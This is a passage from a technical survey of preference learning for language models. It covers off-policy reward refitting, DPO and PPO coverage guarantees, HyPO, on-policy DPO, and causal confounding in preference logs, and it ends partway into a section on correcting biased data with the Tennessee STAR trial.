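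Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, the weighted fit approaches the best reward model of its kind for the current model's answers. With probability 1 − δ, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

4*W*ℜ + *WC*√(2 log(2/δ) / *n*)

where *W* is the largest possible weight, *C* the largest possible loss, *n* the number of comparisons, and ℜ a measure of the reward model's flexibility that shrinks as *n* grows. Their log had 278,496 pairs. At 95% confidence the last term is then about 0.005*WC*, which exceeds *C* itself once *W* passes about 190. Weights for whole answers can easily be far larger than that, and here the weights of two answers multiply.

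In their language-model experiments, they therefore flattened the weights by raising each to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01 and a weight of 0.00004 into 0.99. The guarantee applies to the original weights, not to the nearly equal ones they used in the refits.

### The summarisation and chatbot experiments

In these experiments, a stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. It chose the better answer in each training pair and evaluated the finished models. Researchers often use this design because it lets them measure "true" quality cheaply. However, the reward model applied one fixed standard and always chose the answer it scored higher, whereas human annotators disagree with one another and with themselves.

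The main task was to summarise Reddit posts. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters and counted how often its summary beat the dataset's reference summary. They also tested parts of the method separately, with one run of each version:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a refreshed KL reference | 67.5% |
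| Full method, *m* = 2 | 68.6% |
| Full method, *m* = 3 | 71.7% |

Refreshing the KL reference while keeping the original stale reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the full method. The refits account for at most the remaining 4.2 points. In a separate comparison with three runs per method, PPO averaged 62.9% and the full method 73.6%, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. The full method's advantage over PPO is therefore fairly reliable, but much of the 4.2 points could be due to chance.

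Refreshing the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether ordinary PPO with a weaker penalty would do as well. The weaker penalty improved PPO, but it still did worse than the method with a refreshed reference. Further refits raised the win rate to 74.4% and then 74.9%, which suggests that the benefit levels off at around *m* = 5.

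The experiments do not include the most important comparison here, a reward model refitted with equal weights. Flattening had already made the weights almost equal, and varying its strength produced no clear trend. With exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. Some of the gain may come just from switching to a second reward model with different accidental errors. The clearest support for the theory comes from a two-dimensional toy problem with unflattened weights and a deliberately small reward model, where three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible one while PPO stopped improving.

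The improvements were smaller on a chatbot task that used short instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method's win rate was 69.5%, compared with 66.1% for PPO and 67.6% for DPO. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate from 21.3% to 24.5%, and *m* = 2 did slightly better at 25.3%. These results also came from single runs. On the summarisation task, the method also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as labeller and judge, scoring 70.4% to PPO's 57.0%.

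The method adds a modest amount of computation, taking about 19% longer than PPO in the paper's timing test. But it needs the starting model's probability for every logged answer, which many logs don't include.

### Two reward functions that fit the same log

Importance weighting requires that the old model could have written any answer the current model writes. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this condition because they give every possible answer a probability above zero. But a finite log contains only the answers that the old model wrote.

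Suppose that the starting model gives a short answer half the time, a detailed answer almost half the time, and a clarifying question once in 10,000 answers. A log of 1,000 pairs will probably contain no clarifying questions. People prefer the detailed answer to the short one 80% of the time, so the fitted scores must differ by 1.39. Two reward functions achieve this:

| | Short answer | Detailed answer | Clarifying question |
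|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 0 | 1.39 | −3 |
| Reward function 2 | 0 | 1.39 | +3 |

The two functions agree on the probability of every logged choice, so they have the same loss. Reweighting changes only how much each comparison counts, so it cannot separate them. A larger reward model would not help either, unless it happened to generalise well to clarifying questions.

What training does with the guess depends on the KL penalty. The policy that maximises average score minus the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

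π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Under reward function 1, clarifying questions almost disappear. Under reward function 2, they make up 0.08% of answers when β is 1, 11% when β is 0.25, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. If people dislike clarifying questions as much as reward function 1 implies, the model trained with β = 0.1 has learned to give the worst answer nearly every time. Its reward model would still score very well on held-out comparisons from the log.

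### Global and partial coverage

DPO has no separate reward model and fails in a different way. Its loss depends only on how the trained model's probabilities for the two logged answers have changed relative to each other. In the example, with β = 1, the detailed answer must become four times as likely as the short one. A model that gives 20% short answers and 80% detailed answers meets this requirement, but so does one that gives 10% short answers, 40% detailed answers and 50% clarifying questions. Both have the same DPO loss, although nothing in the log supports the clarifying questions.

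PPO does not have this freedom. It repeatedly samples answers from the current model and applies the KL penalty to them, so a model that began to ask many clarifying questions would pay for it directly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem about two kinds of coverage:

- *Global coverage* limits the ratio π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) to a constant *C*_global for every prompt, every answer and every possible policy π.
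- *Partial coverage* sets a limit *C*_partial on the same ratio, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Let *J* be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's answers. (DPO's "learned reward" is the one implied by the change in its probabilities.) Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible *J* is at most proportional to

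- *C*_global · √ε for DPO
- *C*_partial · √ε for training with a reward model and fresh samples, as in PPO

The proof for PPO first shows that if the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2*R*/β. Coverage therefore matters only for policies within that bound.

They also show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and DPO's implied rewards for the other two are each only 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each of those two gets exp(−0.01/0.1) ≈ 90.5% of the probability it should have, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The reference model gives that answer zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and *J* is −∞. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, a close relative of DPO.

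The penalty is infinite because the reference model gives the third answer zero probability. If the reference model gave that answer once in 10,000 times, its 9.5% share would add only about 0.07 to the penalty, and the harm would depend mostly on how bad the answer was. Global coverage is also an unworkable requirement for free text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. At least one of them must have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, so *C*_global is at least 10⁴⁵⁰. The theorem explains how DPO can drift, but a company can't use it to judge whether its log is good enough for DPO.

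PPO's guarantee can be weak as well. In the example, clarifying questions make up 11% of answers when β is 0.25, which is 1,100 times their original share, so *C*_partial is at least 1,100 for policies that far from the reference. An error in their score barely affects ε, because they almost never appear in the log, but the bound multiplies √ε by *C*_partial. The guarantee also requires bounded scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would defeat PPO too if the reward model could give the third answer an unlimited score, but they defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise scores. They prove that partial coverage is enough for PPO but don't show that it is necessary.

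### When a model can generalise to answers outside the log

In the clarifying-question example, we could not infer the missing answer's score from the scores of the logged answers. Real reward models share features between answers, so the logged answers can determine the score of a missing one. If the score rises linearly with the amount of detail, and medium detail beats low detail 80% of the time, then high detail should beat medium detail 80% of the time, even if the log contains no highly detailed answers.

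Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial answers described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and training with a reward model raised the probability of the best answer and lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the log. This may explain why developers sometimes see DPO lower the probability of both answers in a pair and still produce a better model. In a second simulation, the answers shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of answers outside the log without any information about their quality.

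This kind of generalisation depends on the shared features keeping the same relationship to people's preferences. In the length example, people liked longer answers only up to a point, so a straight line fitted to short answers made wrong predictions about long ones. The log alone isn't enough to find that point.

### HyPO: new answers without new labels

Song and colleagues also propose a training method, *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which adds PPO's protection against drift to DPO. At each step the developer computes the DPO loss on a batch of logged comparisons. The current model then writes new answers to prompts from the same dataset, and the developer uses them to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. Training minimises

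DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody rates the new answers, and no reward model scores them. They serve only to measure how far the model has moved.

HyPO would distinguish between the two models that DPO could not, because it favours the one with the lower KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence is about 0.2 for the model that gives 20% short and 80% detailed answers, and about 4.0 for the model that asks clarifying questions half the time. HyPO would favour the first model even if people loved clarifying questions, because the divergence doesn't measure what people prefer.

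When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. HyPO also reduced the divergence from the reference model, from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. All figures are averages over three runs.

The results for general chat are less impressive. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, neither method improved the average, which was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO's win rate on summaries was also below published results for PPO. Song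 and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the one implied by DPO, a possibility their coverage theorem does not address.

### New answers with new labels

Researchers call several different procedures "online". In PPO and HyPO, the current model generates new answers during training, but all the human judgements still come from the old log. In *on-policy DPO*, a labeller also compares the new answers in each round.

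| Method | New answers from the current model? | Source of preference information |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Old labels |
| HyPO | Yes, for the KL penalty only | Old labels |
| PPO | Yes | Reward model fitted to old labels |
| Off-policy corrected reward modelling | Yes | Reward model refitted to reweighted old labels |
| On-policy DPO | Yes | New labels in each round |

We need new labels to find out whether people like clarifying questions. Suppose training against reward function 2 has raised clarifying questions to 11% of the model's answers. In a new round of 1,000 pairs, about 200 would compare a clarifying question with another kind of answer, so the training that made the reward model stale has also produced the answers needed to correct it. Against a detailed answer, the clarifying question should win 83% of the time if reward function 2 is right and about 1% of the time if reward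 function 1 is right.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let *C* measure how poorly the starting model covers the target policy, *R* how far the target may be from the starting model, and ε the error the developer will accept. In the worst case, any method that uses only comparisons of the starting model's answers needs a number of labels proportional to *C*/ε². On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of *R*²/ε² and *C* · log(*R*/ε). With *C* = 1,000, *R* = 3 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, such a method needs about 100,000 labels and on-policy DPO needs about 3,400.

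The reduction in labels comes from later rounds. The first round still needs about *C* labels because the starting model rarely writes the informative answers. Once an update makes those answers more common, each later label provides more information. The proof assumes that the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the trained model can reach the target. The model would learn a labeller's odd preferences just as quickly.

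Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with five passes of ordinary DPO over the first round's data. On-policy DPO improved quickly, while ordinary DPO stopped improving or got worse after the first pass. On a chat task, three rounds of on-policy DPO gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes of ordinary DPO. But each new round brought new labels, so on-policy DPO had five times as many labelled pairs in the summary experiment. The comparison therefore shows that fresh data beat repeated data, but it does not test the theorem's claim about equal numbers of labels. Reward models again supplied all the labels.

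Earlier evidence fits the coverage account more closely. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Tang and colleagues found that models trained offline were better at picking the preferred answer in a pair but wrote worse answers than models trained online. Using larger models did not close the gap. A model can rank other models' answers well and still write poor ones if its own answers differ from those it learned to rank.

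### Adding new comparisons to old ones

A company that collects new labels must also decide what to do with its old log. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three options over four rounds of labelling and training. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the answers in place of humans. The reward model for the next stage of training was then trained on the newest comparisons alone, all the comparisons so far, or a mixed sample no larger than one round's comparisons.

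Keeping everything worked best. The other two options gave similar results, and all three did much better than a single round, in which true quality collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons had four times as much data as the others, so its advantage may come more from the amount of data than from any special value in old comparisons. Old comparisons were also unusually safe to keep in this experiment because the simulated labeller's preferences never changed. If a company rewrote its instructions to annotators between rounds, pooling the labels would mix two standards.

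Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart each round from the original model. Models that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the current model and got much of their improvement from moving the KL reference along with it. Among many differences between the two experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a far weaker KL penalty, which probably let their models drift further before each correction. A developer who moves the reference without new labels should at least check that the previous round ended with a real improvement.

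Kim and colleagues propose taking half the comparisons in each round from the current model and half from a fixed set of prompts and answers, chosen before training to reveal as much as possible about every feature. They prove that two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting model's coverage. The design requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and they did not test it in their language-model experiments. An old log that already contains varied answers could supply part of the fixed half.

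### Errors that coverage does not explain

Better coverage does not always close the gap between DPO and training with a reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) assume that developers have unlimited comparisons and examine what happens if a model is too limited to represent the right answer.

If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the chat model can't represent the ideal policy, the two-stage method finds the best policy the chat model can represent, and DPO may not. On-policy sampling does not necessarily help DPO in this case, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. If instead the chat model can represent the ideal policy but the reward model can't represent people's preferences, DPO can do better because it doesn't use a reward model. When both models are limited in the same way, ordinary DPO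 and the two-stage method perform equally well, and on-policy DPO can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using a reward model as the source of true preferences. The two-stage method did better when they froze half of the chat model's layers, and on-policy DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) makes the related argument that DPO finds the right policy if the chat model's probabilities can express people's true rewards, but is otherwise unreliable. Its proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds adjustable variables to the training problem and does not rely on new answers.

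DPO can also need more data than a reward model. People may care about only a few features of an answer, and a reward model can use that to learn from fewer comparisons. DPO has to learn probabilities for each successive token, which combine the reward with the starting model's own probabilities. In an artificial two-token task with *d* features, of which only *k* matter, Shi and colleagues prove that the reward model's squared error after *n* comparisons can shrink like *k* log(*d*)/*n*, while DPO's can shrink no faster than *d*/*n*. With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the reward model's error would be about 14 times smaller for the same number of comparisons, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real prompts and answers, the reward model's advantage was larger when there was less data.

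## When the people who write the prompts also judge the answers

New labels can show what people think of answers the old model never gave, but they don't separate an answer's effect from the tastes of the person judging it. In most chat products the person who rates an answer also wrote the prompt, so the log doesn't show what they would have thought of an answer to someone else's question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask what a reward model can learn from this kind of data.

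For each person, *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) is 1 if they would prefer answer *y* to answer *y*′ when shown prompt *x*, and 0 otherwise. These choices are potential outcomes, and the log records only a few of them. The quantity of interest is the average of *L* over all users, including those who would never have written *x*.

### Five conditions

Three standard conditions allow an analyst to calculate that average from the log:

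- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make if assigned that prompt and pair. This can fail if people favour whichever answer is on the left and the log does not record positions.
- *No confounding*: *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) is independent of which prompt and answers a person actually saw. The medical experts who both see more jargon and like it more violate this condition.
- *Positivity*, the strict form of coverage: every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing.

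Together they give

E[*L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′)] = E[*L* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*, *Y*′ = *y*′]

The left side is what all users would choose on average, and the right side is what the people who saw those texts chose.

For free text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with their weaker requirement about features, which consists of two conditions:

- *Latent sufficiency*: ratings depend on the text only through a set of features, such as topic, tone and correctness.
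- *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

("Latent" means the log does not record the features directly.) Under these conditions, an analyst can predict reactions to a new model's answer from reactions to old answers with the same features.

The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a longer list of features makes sufficiency more plausible but makes each combination rarer. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of answer and about a million ordered pairs. Training a reward model takes fewer of these pairs if each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, but that assumption is often wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. The prompt therefore changes which answer wins, whereas a bonus that depended only on the prompt would be the same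 for both answers and cancel out.

### Features that usually occur together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment shows what happens when some combinations are rare. It uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined an artificial reward as one quarter of an answer's truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. The answer with the higher reward won, and ties were broken at random. The reward models received only the texts and the winners, not the scores.

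The four training sets had 15,000 pairs each and differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. The tests used new pairs from the same distribution and "shifted" pairs in which the more truthful answer was always worse at following instructions.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
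| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on shifted pairs but by only 1.7 on similar pairs. The shifted pairs were harder even with no correlation, presumably because the two qualities always favoured different answers. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the correlation's effect than the gap between the columns. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would ordinarily get.

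The cause is a shortage of informative pairs. If one answer is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it wins whatever the weights are. Only a pair in which the qualities disagree gives information about the weights. Suppose one answer scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for instruction-following, and another scores 3 and 4. The true rewards are 3.5 and 3.75, so the second answer wins, but a reward model that weighted the qualities equally would pick the first. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that disagree is

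1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The rate of disagreement is 50% when the correlation ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. More data would eventually provide enough disagreements in each case. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no disagreements and the weights would not be identified.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the log is a poor test for this problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme case with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Their reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training examples, and the reward model had learned to favour movement in that direction, even past the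 mouth and behind the patient's head.

### When the prompt gives away the judge's objective

The second experiment studies confounding, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH-RLHF). As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains, crowdworkers for the helpfulness part asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. The objective therefore determined both the prompts people wrote and the standard they judged by.

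Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, noticed that a reward model trained on both parts could recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To break the link between prompt type and standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective, judging answers to provocative prompts for helpfulness and answers to ordinary prompts for harmlessness. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original human judge, the two agreed 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say is similar to the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers in the original project.

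Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the combined labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the prompt type matched the judge's objective ranged from 50%, where the two were unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. The reward models received the judge's objective but not the prompt type. All three used the same fixed text representations from a Llama model:

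- The *base* model took the objective as an extra input alongside the text.
- The *multihead* model first computed features of the text without using the objective, then passed them to one of two scoring networks, one for each objective.
- The *adversarial* model added a classifier that tried to guess the objective from those features. Training adjusted the features to predict preferences well while making the classifier fail.

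The adversarial design aims to remove traces of the prompt type that merely happen to go with an objective. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons where the prompt type and the objective did not match:

| Matching comparisons in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

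When trained without any mismatched comparisons, all three models scored just below 55% on them, where guessing would score 50%. On matching comparisons, they scored 64.1%, 67.9% and 68.4%. A developer who tested only on data like the original log would have chosen the adversarial model, which did worst on the mismatched comparisons.

Architecture did help once the training data contained some mismatches. With 20% mismatches, the adversarial model beat a base model trained with 50%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a related technique that splits the text's features into two parts and trains one to carry no information about the reward.

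The figures probably overstate the effect of confounding, because the judge changed along with the objective. Humans labelled the matching comparisons and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. A model trained only on matching comparisons therefore learned only from human labels, but its mismatched test used only GPT-3.5 labels. Adding mismatches to the training data may have taught the models how GPT-3.5 tends to label, as well as how to separate the two objectives.

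The adversarial method also assumes that the prompt type is irrelevant to people's preferences, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's own example about conciseness shows that the type of task can change what people want. A classifier that predicts the objective can't distinguish misleading clues from relevant ones, so the method could discard both.

### Who asks what

The researchers assigned the objectives in HH-RLHF, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose their own topics in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, although some conversations had to concern values or controversies. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds, and had them write prompts and rate answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations.

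After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in which answers they preferred. Background can therefore affect both the prompt and the rating, as confounding requires. But the groups' prompts overlapped far more than those for the different objectives in HH-RLHF. In 84% of clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample.

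Whether this confounding matters depends on how the company will use the reward model. In the jargon example, suppose experts write 90% of the prompts on a niche medical topic. Experts prefer the answer with jargon 80% of the time, and novices prefer it 30% of the time. The log then shows 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75% support for jargon. If half of all users are experts, a random sample of users would show only 55%. The 75% figure is right if the same mix of people keeps asking these questions. It is misleading if more novices ask about the topic, or if the reward model learns to favour jargon in everyday questions too.

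Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, but people may still disagree about which answer is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any unrecorded influence on a judgement *hidden context*. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called *Borda count*. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave out the grant, even though the information matters a great deal to the students who need it.

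Hidden context can sometimes be detected from the log. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when all the comparisons concerned helpfulness, 77% when they all concerned harmlessness, and 53% when the two were mixed. A developer could take a drop like this as a sign that people are judging by different standards, but could not tell from it what those standards are.

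### Carrying a result to a new population

A company that does record the relevant trait can correct for a change in who its users are. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

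P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · P\*(*z*)

Here do(*x*) means the researcher sets the treatment to *x* rather than letting people choose it, *z* is the age group, and the star marks the new population. This *transport formula* averages the trial's results across age groups, weighting each group by its share of the new population.

In the earlier example with assistants A and B, half of the users were experts. Suppose the company enters a market where only 20% are. The formula gives

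- A: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76%
- B: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 90 = 86%

Both figures are 6 points higher than in the original trial because the new population has more novices, who are easier to please. B's lead stays at 10 points because it is the same among novices and experts. If experts had preferred B by 10 points and novices had preferred A by 10, the assistants would have tied in the original population and A would lead by 6 points in the new one.

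The formula requires the results for each group. If the trial did not record expertise, the company knows only that B satisfied 80% of a population that was half experts. B could have satisfied 60% of experts and 100% of novices, or the reverse. Its satisfaction rate in the new market could then be anywhere from 68% to 92%, and A's from 52% to 88%. If the trial recorded expertise but included no novices, the company would know nothing about the novices who make up 80% of the new market, and B's rate could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. The original HH-RLHF data has this second kind of gap because it contains no judgements of helpfulness on provocative prompts.

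Recording a proxy for expertise, such as subscription, may not be enough. Suppose that 80% of experts and 20% of novices pay for a subscription. In the original population, B satisfies 74% of subscribers and 86% of other users. In the new market only 32% of users subscribe, so reweighting by subscription gives 0.32 × 74 + 0.68 × 86 ≈ 82%, but the correct figure is 86%. The estimate is wrong because only half of subscribers in the new market are experts, compared with 80% in the original population. If instead the company cut its prices in the original market and more of the same people subscribed, reweighting would change the estimate, even though the correct figure would still be 80%.

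### Which differences block transport

Pearl and Bareinboim represent these cases with *selection diagrams*. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then adds a marker, *S*, pointing to every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. In the example with the new market, *S* points to expertise. The analyst omits an arrow from *S* to satisfaction on the assumption that users with the same expertise respond alike in both places. Reweighting by a set of recorded traits works if *S* gives no further information about satisfaction once users have been assigned an assistant and we know those traits.

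| Difference between the populations | Can a trial result carry over? |
|---|---|
| People choose between the assistants differently | Yes, unchanged, because the trial assigned the assistants |
| The mix of a recorded trait differs, but each group responds as before | Yes, after reweighting |
| Only a stand-in differs, such as how many experts subscribe | Yes, unchanged |
| The mix of an unrecorded trait that affects ratings differs | Not in general |
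| The same kind of person responds differently | Not from the trial alone |
| The trial omitted a group | Not for that group, without a further assumption |

The analyst has to know which row applies because, as Pearl and Bareinboim point out, a difference in a trait and a difference in its stand-in can fit the same data but require different formulas. They consider only natural differences between populations, not differences created by the way a sample was drawn, so selection into feedback needs separate treatment. According to Hünermund and Bareinboim, if the search algorithms find no formula, none exists under the stated assumptions.

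A new model changes the answers and perhaps the users. If the log covers the new model's combinations of features, and each group still responds to them as before, a developer can reweight old reactions to match the new mix of answers. If better models have raised users' expectations, the same person will rate the same answer lower. *S* then points to satisfaction, and the developer needs new ratings.

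### Changing prompts and answers on purpose

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better architectures can't make up for missing data, and that developers should intervene in what people see, ideally by assigning prompts and answers at random across a representative group. A cheaper version would keep the large log and ask some people to judge answers to other people's prompts. In their second experiment, making 10% of the training comparisons mismatched raised the adversarial model's accuracy on such comparisons by 5.4 points, but the base model's by only 1.0.

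Borrowed prompts have a drawback that the experiment could not reveal. A novice can judge whether an answer to a cardiologist's question is clear but may not know what the cardiologist needed. The novice's rating therefore shows how novices react to the text rather than how well the answer serves the cardiologist.

Developers can also intervene on the answers by generating two that differ in one feature, such as formality. They can then estimate that feature's effect by averaging people's choices over many prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest concentrating on the comparisons the reward model is least certain about, and balancing them across groups of users. Generating the pairs requires a model that can change one feature without changing the others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs that differ mainly in one relevant attribute, but warns that the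 edits may change irrelevant features too. It therefore adds pairs in which both answers respond to an unrelated question, and labels them as ties. These pairs teach the reward model not to value features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

Another proposal is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that this helped in simulated robot tasks even when 75% of the comparisons had no reason attached. People's accounts of their own preferences should be treated with some caution, though. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities mattered to them, and the answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

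Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their experiments gave the reward models the judge's true objective, which a real log rarely contains. They suggest inferring the objective from users' reasons, demographics or past conversations. They add that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings might allow weaker conditions. Neither experiment collected new human feedback, so the case for interventions is based on the theory and on rearranging existing data.

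*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) suggests *sensitivity analysis* when a confounder is unrecorded. The analyst works out how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the medical example, the log shows 75% support for jargon. Suppose the analyst believes that experts wrote 90% of those prompts but make up half of all users. Most users would then reject jargon only if fewer than about 19% of novices preferred it. A small survey of novices could estimate the actual percentage, which the log can't provide.

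## Correcting a large biased dataset with a small trial: class sizes and job training

A trial of a few hundred people can show how biased a much larger log is. To test methods that use a trial this way, researchers take a finished randomised trial whose result they know, keep a small part intact, alter the rest to imitate a biased log, and check whether the two parts together recover the known result.

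### Class sizes in Tennessee

The Tennessee STAR experiment began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small classes (13–17 pupils) or regular ones (22–25). *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) used the first-grade test scores of 4,218 of these pupils to estimate how the effect of a small class varies with a pupil's recorded traits *x*, such as age, sex, race and whether the pupil received free lunches.

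Let τ(*x*) be the true average effect for pupils with traits *x*, and ω(*x*) the difference that the biased data show between small-class and regular-class pupils with those traits. The correction needed is η(*x*) = τ(*x*) − ω(*x*). *Experimental grounding* estimates it in four steps:

1. Fit an estimate ω̂(*x*) to the large biased dataset with any standard method.
2. Give each pupil *i* in the trial an effect score, *sᵢ* = *TᵢYᵢ*/*e* − (1 − *Tᵢ*)*Yᵢ*/(1 − *e*). Here *Y* is the test result, *T* is 1 for a small class and 0 for a regular one, and *e* is the probability of assignment to a small class.
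3. Find the θ that minimises Σᵢ (*sᵢ* − ω̂(*xᵢ*) − θᵀ*xᵢ*)², where θᵀ*x* is a weighted sum of the traits.
4. Add the correction back: τ̂(*x*) = ω̂(*x*) + θ̂ᵀ*x*.

The scores in step 2 are right on average but very noisy. In the earlier trial of assistants A and B, *e* is 0.5, so a satisfied user of B scores +2, a satisfied user of A scores −2, and a dissatisfied user scores 0. B satisfies 80% of its users and A 70%, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.1, which is B's true advantage of 10 percentage points. The scores' standard deviation is about 1.7, or 17 times the effect. Subtracting a typical outcome from every *Y* before computing the scores would halve the noise here without adding bias.

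### Extrapolating the bias instead of the effect

The trial may leave out some of the people in the log, so the analyst has to extrapolate. Kallus and colleagues extrapolate the bias, which they assume has a simpler form than the effect.

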